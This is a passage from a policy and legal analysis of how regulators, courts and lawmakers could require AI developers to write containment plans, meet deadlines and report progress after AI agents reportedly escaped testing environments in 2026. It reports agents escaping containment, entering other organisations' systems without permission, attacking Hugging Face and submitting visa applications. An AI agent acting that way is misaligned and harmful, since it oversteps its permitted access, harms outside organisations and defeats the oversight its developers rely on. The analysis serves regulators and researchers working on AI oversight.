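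The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that Virkkunen revealed them to journalists in Lisbon a few days later. Both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but she said that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which of them had happened in Europe and which models were involved. The Commission received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*.

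In early December, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

These reports appear to disagree about whether the EU had opened an investigation by December, mostly because they use the term differently. The October stories used "investigating" to mean sending requests, whereas Bloomberg's sources were talking about formal proceedings, which come later and which the Commission had not announced.

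It is less clear when the Commission first asked about the escapes. Bloomberg's sources say it was in October. But Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the earlier requests were general ones about companies' safety measures, their use of outside testers and their monitoring of models on the market. By her account, the specific questions about incidents came on 6 November. KultureGeek reports two requests to each company. These could be a general request in August, which the public only heard about in October, and a specific one in November. They could also be requests about the incidents in October and November, if KultureGeek left out the August round. The AI Office reportedly found the voluntary documents insufficient, which suggests a separate request in October, but Virkkunen's account suggests otherwise.

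By early December, the Commission had publicly used only Article 91. Nobody had reported an evaluation under Article 92 or a request for measures under Article 93. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that requests for information always come first and that investigations can follow.

### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

The agents escaped during testing, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at that stage. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model before the company places it on the market. Punto Informatico reports that some legal experts conclude the Act covers only models already on sale. The exclusion doesn't extend to testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory, so an escape doesn't qualify.

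Accounts from the Commission's side differ on whether the Act applies during testing. An official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase itself. The Act would apply if a model got out of the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen went further in a Reuters interview relayed by Cointelegraph, saying that the Act covers the whole life cycle of these models. Bloomberg's sources suggested, as the first section mentioned, that the fault could lie in the company's risk assessment during its research.

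The official's version would be of little use for a supervisory order. If the Act begins to apply only when an agent escapes, the Commission can punish the developer or demand repairs afterwards, but it can't require a containment plan before the next test. Virkkunen's version would let the Commission require that plan in advance.

Her reading has some support in the Act. Article 55 requires suppliers to assess and reduce large-scale risks that may arise from a model's *development*, as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines for suppliers also treat everything a company builds from one large training run as a single model, both before and after release. If an escaped agent ran on a new version of a model already on sale, the Commission could argue that the Act already applied to that version. That argument would fail for an entirely new model, and the guidelines don't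 bind the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the Act means. The exclusion in Article 2 also explicitly mentions testing, so the developers have a serious case.

Binding commitments would let the Commission and a developer avoid the question of whether the Commission can demand a containment plan. A developer that offers a plan to end a dispute has little reason to keep contesting that power, but it will offer less if its lawyers expect to win.

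### State laws on safety plans

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. They must write, publish and follow a safety plan, and review it at least once a year. If they make an important change to the plan, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change within 30 days.

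Unlike the disputed parts of the AI Act, SB 53 clearly covers models that a company uses only internally. The plan has to address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer also has to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessment of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. This is probably the closest thing in American AI law to a regular progress report, but the office can't send the plan back for revision. The developer must also report incidents, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury.

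The developer sets its own standard by writing the plan, and no official approves it. "It’s totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. The Attorney General can seek a penalty in court if the developer doesn't publish a plan or doesn't follow it.

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation, described by Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, rests on a comparison of OpenAI's published plan with what it published about its models. In May OpenAI issued a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI committed to assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of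 control. It would assign the model one of three tiers for each risk, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and published no tier for any of them.

OpenAI replied that it was confident it was complying. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under a different document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the Frontier Governance Framework explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

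That reply doesn't account for the missing tiers. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework also has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that the July incident had just made prominent. OpenAI might still have a defence if the newer document commits it to less than the Midas Project thinks. A court would have to decide that, and only the Attorney General can bring the case.

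In this dispute, an outside group with no special access could check a company's conduct against its plan because SB 53 made the company publish the plan. But the group could not show that the plan was good, and SB 53 gave it no reason to try. A developer that wants to avoid such accusations can also promise less in the next version of its plan, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

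New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers. The department supervises banks and insurers, so its staff have long experience of reading companies' accounts of their own risks and may ask better questions than an emergency-management office would. But the Act doesn't appear to make developers wait for the office's approval.

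Illinois has taken up the subject in Senate Bill 315. In that measure, as in the California and New York laws, the important detail for a supervisory order is whether any official can reject a plan. A duty to publish a plan or have it audited doesn't give any official that power.

### *People v. OpenAI*

Attorney General Bonta relied mainly on laws other than SB 53 when he sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The title page of the complaint names two older statutes but not SB 53. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), by the California Attorney General's Office, the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

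Bonta brings one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it tests its models, and that it allowed agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. For example, he says that OpenAI never put in place the continuous, robust monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. The Unfair Competition Law also lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

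Bonta also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, which in California means something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Authorities have long used this doctrine against polluted water and blocked roads. Judges weigh the harm against the usefulness of the activity. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing is not useful enough to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and anyone who goes online. OpenAI will probably answer that testing lets developers find dangerous abilities before the public encounters them. The state can therefore argue more easily against the way OpenAI tests than against testing itself.

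California Attorney General Bonta asks on the title page for abatement (an order to end the nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". Press summaries add that he wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, he said at his press conference that he wanted the court to direct the company to stop violating the law and to ensure that it develops and tests its models safely. These summaries describe a demand for a result and do not mention a plan, a timetable, progress reports or a monitor, though the full request may include them.

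If the court simply ordered OpenAI to test its models safely, the order would be vague in much the same way as the one the appeals court cancelled in *LabMD*. That decision does not bind a California state court, but California judges also require an injunction to be clear enough for the defendant to know what it forbids. A judge who ruled for the state would need to specify what safe testing involves, and the natural way to find out would be to get a plan from OpenAI.

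The judge would have the power to order a plan. California's Unfair Competition Law allows a court to make whatever orders are necessary to prevent an unfair practice, and to appoint a receiver. Public nuisance law has also produced long-running remedies in the state. In *People v. ConAgra*, a case about lead paint in old houses, a trial court ordered three companies to pay into a fund for finding and removing the paint, and in 2017 an appeals court upheld the order for houses built before 1951. The companies supplied money and public officials could arrange the work, but only OpenAI can rebuild its test environment, so abatement there would depend much more on the defendant's own plan.

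A court order would also let a judge decide when dangerous work can restart. According to Headwaters Wire's summary, on 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on 1 October. The company chose both dates. Under a supervisory order, it would have had to show the judge that it had met the conditions for restarting.

OpenAI disputes that it has to be forced to act. Its spokesperson, Pusateri, pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since July and to its stronger safeguards. He added that OpenAI would keep working constructively with Bonta's office and wanted practical safety standards for the whole industry, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If a judge believes that the company has already corrected the problem,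 the case for a broad injunction becomes weaker. Bonta responds that OpenAI has withheld too much information for outsiders to tell whether it has done so.

The two sides were already arguing about this before the suit. Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, although IBTimes UK places it in October. A subpoena is the state's counterpart to a request for information under the AI Act. It can compel a company to hand over existing documents but not to write a safety plan.

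No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the first reports appeared, and a trial could take years. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction sooner if the state asks for one and makes a strong enough case. A settlement could be even quicker, because OpenAI could agree to a judgment that contains a plan and dates without admitting it broke the law. This seems the most likely way for the California case to produce a supervisory order. Such a judgment would resemble the AI Act's binding commitments, since the company helps write its own obligations in both.

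Other plaintiffs could take the same route. Several attorneys general have said they are investigating breaches tied to OpenAI's models, Reuters reports. Eight states sued the company in October, but their complaints concern harm to ChatGPT's users, so any resulting plan would probably cover released products, not laboratory tests. Advocacy groups have also gone to court, according to a headline carried by Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*. They want to freeze AI companies' models, which is a request for a ban.

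### The U.S. federal government

The Federal Trade Commission, whose order a court vacated in *LabMD*, has the broadest existing federal powers over AI developers' conduct. An FTC official told Reuters in September 2026 that the agency had opened a probe of AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. In such a probe, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena and can require documents, testimony, and written answers or reports. If the company refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The agency can also order companies to file annual or special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing.

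These powers get the FTC information by a deadline, but to obtain a plan it must either prove that the company used an unfair or deceptive practice or persuade the company to accept a consent order. Deception may be easier to prove against AI developers because they have made so many public promises about safety. A company that announces a safeguard and doesn't use it may have deceived its customers even if no law required the safeguard. Bonta uses similar reasoning under California law. This approach discourages developers from making promises, as SB 53 does, because a developer that promises little is harder to accuse.

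The White House has made demands that sound stronger but have less legal authority behind them. On 4 October President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate his administration's AI strategy, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Clayton said on 17 October that the public wants to know that the government is "requiring" AI laboratories to address any harms they cause, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

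Clayton's example was an incident in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. He said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a recurrence. This instruction resembles a short supervisory order in form, since it names results and leaves the method to the company. But MeriTalk's account of his remarks mentions no statute, deadline or penalty. Clayton also said his task force was considering mandatory incident reporting, which suggests he did not think the government could already require it in all cases.

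The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations to the president, but this deadline applies only to the government. The December milestones under the voluntary AI accord have no legal force of their own, although Trump called the accord "morally binding".

Companies may still obey such demands. The federal government is a large customer and can cause a business problems in many ways, so an AI company that ignored the president's task force would be taking a risk. But the difference between pressure and law matters for a supervisory order, because a developer can't appeal an informal demand and nobody can take the developer to court for ignoring one. The terms may never become public, and they can lapse when the official who made the demand loses interest or leaves.

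The executive branch has turned a request into a legal duty before. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives the president powers over industry, to require developers to report on their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. The Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that developers report every quarter, but Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. A president could still use the Act to require reports, but using it to judge whether a safety plan is adequate would be a much bigger step and would invite a court challenge.

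### A bill that would add a judgment of adequacy

Congress could supply the missing powers by enacting the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte. It would bind developers only if Congress passed it and the president signed it. The text dated 22 July 2026 would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. Developers above certain revenue and spending thresholds would have to write, publish and follow a plan within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of crossing the thresholds if that is later. They would also have to review the plan at least once a year and hire an independent auditor each year to check whether they were following it.

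The provisions described so far resemble SB 53 with an audit added. The bill differs more in how it treats "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Private organisations with a federal licence would assess whether these developers followed their plans and whether the plans were adequate. To get a licence, an organisation would have to propose its own methods for judging adequacy, and a procedure for prescribing corrections and checking that the developer makes them.

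Under the bill, safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each was. A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Nobody has good statistics on how often a new model will cause such an event, and the benefits of a general-purpose model are almost as hard to estimate, so two competent assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same plan.

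The bill would also cover internal work more directly than the AI Act does. A developer's plan would have to explain how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. Loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, a case that SB 53's definition leaves out. Reuters reported in November that legislators were debating a proposal for independent security audits of the most powerful models, along with other AI regulation.

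The table shows what each route allowed in early December 2026. "Adequacy" means the power to judge whether a plan is good enough, not just whether the developer has followed it.

| Route | Can it compel a plan? | Can it set dates? | Can it require reports? | Can it judge adequacy? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 91 (requests for information) | No, but it can demand an existing one | Yes, for the reply | Yes, as answers to questions | Only as a basis for later steps | In use since August |
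| AI Act, Article 92 (evaluations) | No | Yes, for access to the model | No | Yes | No reported use |
| AI Act, Article 93 (measures and commitments) | It can require safeguards after an evaluation, or make a company's offer binding | Yes | Yes, if the decision includes them | Yes | No reported use |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Yes, in the statute | Yes, on internal use and incidents | No | In force |
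| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Yes, in the statute | Yes, on incidents | Apparently not | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| California court, *People v. OpenAI* | Yes, if the state wins or OpenAI settles | Yes | Yes | Yes | No ruling |
| FTC | Yes, by an order after a finding or by a consent order | Yes | Yes, even without a finding | Yes, if the order is specific enough | Investigating |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | No | Recommendations due about 1 February 2027 |
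| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | It would | It would | It would | It would, through licensed private assessors | Not law |

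## Dated orders and undertakings that AI companies have already received

By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have given a frontier developer a timetable for controlling its models, but several had set AI companies deadlines on other matters. Italy and Canada secured changes, by set dates, to how ChatGPT handles personal data. California attached conditions to OpenAI's corporate restructuring. Regulators in Europe, Asia and the Americas demanded reports from Elon Musk's social network X, in several cases about Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI built into X.

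### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats and exposed some subscribers' names and partial card details. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of it from the press. On 30 March, it used an emergency power under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, to ban OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT. Within eight days of the ban, the company's managers had met the Garante by video and asked it to lift the ban.

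On 11 April 2023 the Garante agreed to lift the ban, subject to nine conditions. Its decision, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2023), relies on a GDPR power to order a company to comply with the law in a specified way by a specified date. OpenAI had to meet seven of the conditions by 30 April, and the ban would stay in force until it did. The company had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data to train its models. It also had to let people object to that use, give them a way to correct false statements about themselves, and ask every Italian user's age.

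The other two conditions had later dates. By 15 May OpenAI had to run an information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, with content agreed with the Garante. By 31 May it had to submit a plan for verifying users' ages, which would keep out children under 13 and older minors without a parent's consent. It had to start carrying out the plan by 30 September. The Garante also asked for a report on each condition by its due date and warned that it could fine the company for not replying.

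Some of these conditions gave OpenAI much more discretion than others. The Garante specified whom age verification had to keep out but let the company choose the method. It ruled out one legal basis for training on users' data and let OpenAI rely on either users' consent or its own "legitimate interest", which can justify using data without consent. OpenAI could delete a person's data if correcting a false statement about them proved technically impossible.

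OpenAI reported on 28 April, two days early, that it had met the first seven conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. Returning users saw a "welcome back" page with links to the new privacy documents, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI had met some of the seven conditions less fully than its report suggested. The age check accepted whatever date of birth a new user typed. OpenAI said it was still researching the problem of corrections, and it offered people an email address and a form.

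OpenAI submitted its age-verification plan on time, on 31 May, but the plan only listed five possible methods, including Italy's public digital identity system, credit card checks and the use of AI. OpenAI also noted that Europe had no agreed position on age verification. The Garante neither approved the list nor sent it back, and replied on 22 June that it was up to the company to choose a method by September. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had chosen Yoti, a company that verifies ages for other businesses. One proposed method was to estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an error of 1.79 years. With an age limit of 13, an error that large means the software could easily mistake a 12-year-old for a teenager. By November, after a short trial, OpenAI had dropped Yoti's own app and added a credit card check.

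On 15 May OpenAI told the Garante that it had met the requirement for an information campaign through a newspaper interview with its chief technology officer, advertisements in that day's editions of two newspapers, a web page, and a video that it hoped to make with the Garante. The campaign included nothing on radio or television, and OpenAI had not agreed any of the content with the Garante in advance. The Garante objected strongly and gave the company until 19 May, later extended to 23 May, to propose something better. OpenAI then offered to arrange radio and television messages. In June the Garante replied that the proposals fell below its expectations and that it lacked the information to judge what the social media part would achieve.

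The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. Its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) attributes €5.68 million to the campaign and treats that breach as complete on 15 May 2023, so the later offers did not cure it. Another €9 million was for faults that existed before the April order, including the lack of any age check in March 2023, and €320,000 was for failing to notify the Garante of the bug. OpenAI argued that it had little more than a month, had few suitable staff and had to find a budget, or that at worst it had misread the order. The Garante answered that a lack of resources does not excuse a breach of the GDPR.

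The Garante also ordered a second campaign and specified it in much more detail. OpenAI had 60 days to submit a communication plan. It then had to start the campaign within 45 days of the plan's approval, run it for six months and report within 60 days of its end. The first order did not set a length for the campaign, which made it harder to judge how much publicity would have been enough. OpenAI argued on appeal, among other grounds, that the Garante had infringed the principle that legal duties must be definite, an objection similar to the one that succeeded in *LabMD*. But OpenAI clearly breached the first order, however it is read, by running the campaign without radio and television messages and without prior agreement.

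### The ruling in Rome

OpenAI never had to run the second campaign. Its appeal automatically suspended that part of the decision, and in March 2025 a judge also suspended the fine, on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole 2024 decision because the Garante was no longer the right authority when it made it.

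Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles data across several EU countries is supervised mainly by the authority in the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own territory. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised the subsidiary as its EU establishment on 15 February 2024. By then, Italy's Garante had opened its proceedings but had not decided them.

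The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date. It had already passed a continuing breach, about ChatGPT's inaccurate statements, to Ireland. The judge disagreed and held that a case moves to the new lead authority at any point before a final decision. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Separating finished breaches from continuing ones would have made the choice of authority depend on the merits, and might have split one case among several authorities.

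The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), a commentary published the day after the ruling, described the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision, but the court had not yet released its reasons, which concern only the Garante's authority. The commentary more plausibly argued that the findings on the legal basis for training, transparency and age checks would have been difficult to contest on the merits.

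The judgment did not affect the April 2023 order. OpenAI had already carried out most of it, and the Irish authority had not yet become the lead authority when the Garante issued it. The order produced changes within three weeks, but the fine for disobeying part of it came almost 18 months after the missed deadline and was overturned. An authority that supervises a company for several years has to allow for the company reorganising during that time. The AI Act avoids this problem for general-purpose models because the Commission enforces the rules for them itself, wherever in the EU a company is based.

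OpenAI was quickest to meet the seven conditions for restoring its service in Italy. Once the service was back, the Garante could still threaten new measures, but OpenAI had what it wanted, and it met the two later conditions with only a list of options and an inadequate campaign. The ban may not fully explain the difference, because web pages and forms are cheaper than a campaign on national radio and television, and the campaign also needed the Garante's agreement. Even so, an authority that lets a developer restart dangerous tests after meeting some conditions would do well to require the hardest ones before the restart.

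### Canada and OpenAI

Canada's privacy commissioners took much longer to reach a timetable. The federal commissioner received a complaint about ChatGPT in April 2023 and opened a joint investigation with his counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta that May. They published the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) on 6 May 2026. The investigation focused on ChatGPT's early models, and by the time it ended OpenAI had retired those that did not comply with the law.

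The four offices have different powers. According to Mondaq's *Actionable Privacy Practice Takeaways From The Joint Investigation Of OpenAI*, all of them concluded that they could investigate the company and make recommendations or orders, even without an OpenAI office in Canada. But under the current law the federal commissioner can't issue a binding order and has to go to the Federal Court if a company ignores his recommendations. A bill introduced in June 2026 would replace that law. Mondaq's *Privacy Pulse* (2026) explains that the bill would create a new commission with wider enforcement powers and allow penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue or $10 million, whichever is greater.

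OpenAI's promises to the commissioners are therefore better described as undertakings than as compliance with an order. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* lists them. Within three months, the company would tell people who use ChatGPT without signing in that it may train on their chats and that they should not share sensitive information. Within six months, it would make its tools for exporting personal data easier to use, explain better how to challenge an inaccurate answer, and confirm to the commissioners that it had strong protections to keep retired datasets out of active development. It would also test whether its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children and other young relatives who are not public figures themselves.

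This left the company to word the notice, redesign the tools, choose the protections for old datasets and decide how to test the models. It had already made larger changes during the investigation, including a filter to detect and mask names, phone numbers and other personal information in training data, and the dated promises mostly cover the remaining changes.

Counted from the day the findings were published, the two deadlines fell on 6 August and 6 November 2026. Neither OpenAI nor the commissioners appear to have said publicly whether the company met them. The commissioners may well know, because OpenAI also agreed to send them quarterly reports on its commitments, according to *Canadian privacy regulators’ joint investigation into ChatGPT released*, a note by the Canadian law firm DWW. If the quarters run from May, the commissioners should have received two reports by December. Canadians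 would have to rely on the commissioners to publish whether the old datasets were locked away.

### California's memorandum with OpenAI

Attorney General Bonta was dealing with OpenAI long before he sued it in November 2026. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and California's attorney general supervises charities in the state, so he could have gone to court to stop it from restructuring to suit investors. Bonta said in the California Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had investigated the plans for a year and a half and won concessions to protect the charity's assets, give priority to safety and keep the company in California.

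The two sides put these concessions into a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025, which sets out Bonta's conditions for not objecting. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the for-profit company. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not investors' returns. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the Foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings but is not a company director. The memorandum also requires OpenAI to notify the attorney general of certain changes.

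Most of these terms are standing arrangements with no deadline. One exception gave the Foundation a year to appoint another director who does not also sit on the company's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, concedes that this met the requirement but complains that the Foundation did the bare minimum at the last minute. The Foundation did do only the minimum, since the memorandum required two directors who do not sit on both boards, and Christiano and Kolter are the only two among its 11. OpenAI had chances to do more, as it had added two other directors to both boards in July. But the appointment was not really last-minute, because it came 48 days before the deadline. The site also suggests that OpenAI timed the appointment to calm the uproar over the July attack, which is a plausible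 guess based on the dates.

The site criticizes OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement and for dissolving four safety teams, but it doesn't present either as a breach of a stated condition of the memorandum. It also says the memorandum requires the Foundation to give its safety committee enough staff and resources, and it doubts that a few part-time directors can do the job. Bonta would find it hard to prove that the committee's resources are inadequate, because the memorandum doesn't define "enough". The number of directors is public, but only people inside OpenAI know whether the committee sees the right documents or has ever delayed a model.

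The committee's power also concerns the release of models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. So OpenAI could meet both the dated condition and the main safety condition of the memorandum without changing how it tested agents. As in Italy, the authority had the most influence before it gave the company what it wanted. Bonta can still enforce the conditions, but he can no longer refuse to approve the restructuring. A year later, he had to go to court to seek changes to OpenAI's testing.

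### X and Grok

The European Commission's decision against X has the most elaborate timetable of these cases. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It found that X sold its blue check mark in a way that misled users about who was behind an account, kept an inadequate public library of its advertisements, and obstructed researchers entitled to its public data. X had 60 working days (about 12 weeks) to say how it would fix the check mark, and 90 working days (about 18 weeks) to submit an action plan for the other two breaches.

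The Act requires the action plan to include an independent audit of the measures and to name the auditors. A board of national regulators has a month to give its opinion, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether the plan is good enough and to set a period for carrying it out. If X doesn't comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalties. This procedure has every part of a supervisory order, including an authority that can reject the plan. However, the decision did not concern Grok, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models do not include this procedure. Their nearest equivalent is a commitment that the developer has to offer.

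At the turn of the year, X's users found that Grok would undress people in photographs on request. On 2 January 2026, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told X to review Grok's safeguards, remove unlawful images and report within 72 hours on what it had done. If X didn't comply, it could lose its legal protection from liability for what its users post. X asked for more time and got until 7 January. Indian officials later told journalists that X had admitted mistakes, blocked about 3,500 posts and deleted more than 600 accounts.

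Brazil's data protection authority, consumer protection office and federal prosecutors jointly sent recommendations to X in January. They were unconvinced by X's response, and in February they ordered the company to stop Grok from producing such images and reportedly gave it five working days to show what it had done.

A deadline of a few days suits an emergency in which the company can switch something off. X could block posts and accounts within hours and restrict image editing almost as fast. But nobody can redesign and test a model's safeguards in 72 hours, so the authority is likely to receive a count of deletions. That count measures how much the company has done, but it is little help in predicting how Grok will handle photographs in future.

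Canada's federal privacy commissioner started an investigation in the same month and published his findings in June. Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?* reports that he rejected X and xAI's argument that users were responsible because they had typed the requests, and held the companies accountable for misuse they could have foreseen. The breach was continuing at that point, according to the headline of McLauchlan (2026), *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. X and xAI are to send the commissioner quarterly reports and third-party audits until they have resolved the problem, whereas OpenAI's Canadian promises end on a set date. Requiring reports until the problem is resolved is safer when nobody knows how long a fix will take, provided that somebody defines "resolved".

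### Which deliverables outsiders could check

A regulator with few staff benefits when journalists, researchers and users can spot a missed deadline themselves. The companies' obligations differed greatly in how easily outsiders could do this.

| Deliverable | Due | What an outsider could check | What only the company or the regulator could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy notice and objection forms (Italy) | 30 April 2023 | Whether they were on the website | Whether an objection kept the data out of training |
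| Information campaign (Italy) | 15 May 2023 | Whether it appeared in each medium | Whether OpenAI had agreed the content with the Garante |
| Age verification (Italy) | Plan by 31 May 2023, in use from 30 September | Whether a test user could get past it | How often it misjudged real users |
| Notice to signed-out users (Canada) | About 6 August 2026 | Whether it was there | Very little |
| Protection of retired datasets (Canada) | About 6 November 2026 | Nothing | Who could still use the data |
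| Second Foundation-only director (California) | 27 October 2026 | The names on both boards | How freely the director could act |
| Well-resourced safety committee (California) | No date | Almost nothing | Its staff, its access and its decisions |
| Advertisement library (EU) | Action plan within 90 working days | Whether searches worked | Which advertisements were missing |
| End to sexualised images by Grok (India, Brazil) | Days | Whether Grok still produced them | How many requests got through |

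The easiest items to check were those the company had to show the public anyway, but outsiders could mostly see only that they existed and learned little about whether they worked. Anyone could find OpenAI's objection form in April 2023, but someone who filled it in could not tell whether the company had removed their data from the next training run. Grok is an exception because a researcher can type a request and check the image it produces.

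### How close these duties come to controlling a model in development

A duty to contain a model during testing is more like the hidden items in the table than the visible ones. Agents run on the company's own computers, so outsiders learn of a failure only if an agent reaches them, as one reached Hugging Face. The nearest parallel is Canada's condition on retired datasets, which covers what staff can do with internal material while they build new models. The main evidence of compliance there is the company's own confirmation. If regulators accept that proof for old data, developers will probably offer it for test environments too, where a mistake could do much more harm.

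The Italian case suggests one way for an authority to enforce rules without seeing inside a company. The GDPR requires a company to be able to *demonstrate* that it complies. When the Garante asked whether OpenAI had settled on a legal basis for training before it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, the company produced an assessment whose first draft dated from February 2023 and another with no date. The Garante treated the missing proof as a breach, so it did not have to establish what OpenAI's staff had been thinking in 2022. The court in Rome never ruled on that finding, but the method would be easy to apply to AI safety. An order could require a developer to keep a dated record of each containment test and could treat a missing record as a failed test, so that the authority would not need to prove that an agent could have escaped.

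Age verification also resembles containment in that neither had an agreed method in 2023. For age verification, the Garante set the aim and left the method open. OpenAI changed its methods after a few weeks of use, as one would hope from a company learning how to solve a problem. An age check that wrongly admits some 12-year-olds may still be worth having, because each error does limited harm and the company can keep improving the system. But a test environment that usually contains its agents is much less reassuring when a single escape can involve hundreds of them. An order about containment would therefore need to require much better results before the developer started work, and could rely less on later correction.

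The cases also differ in what the authority could threaten to take away. Italy could cut OpenAI off from Italian users, and India could expose X to lawsuits over its users' posts, because both companies were doing business in those countries. A model in development has no users for a regulator to cut off. A foreign regulator could still restrict the developer's other products, as the Garante did, but the developer could continue its tests in a Californian laboratory in the meantime. A court or regulator with power over the laboratory is best placed to impose conditions on the tests.

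Timing may be the hardest part of these cases to apply to escaped agents. Canada's commissioners took three years to investigate OpenAI's models, and OpenAI had withdrawn those models by the time the investigation ended. The findings still apply to later models because OpenAI still collects and filters data in broadly similar ways. Findings about how one generation of agents escaped would probably go out of date sooner, since the next generation may escape in other ways. The Garante set its conditions 12 days after the ban, before it had finished investigating, and kept the right to add more. An authority dealing with escaped agents would need to work at closer to that speed, even though it would sometimes set the wrong conditions and have to change them.

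## How deadlines and milestones are set

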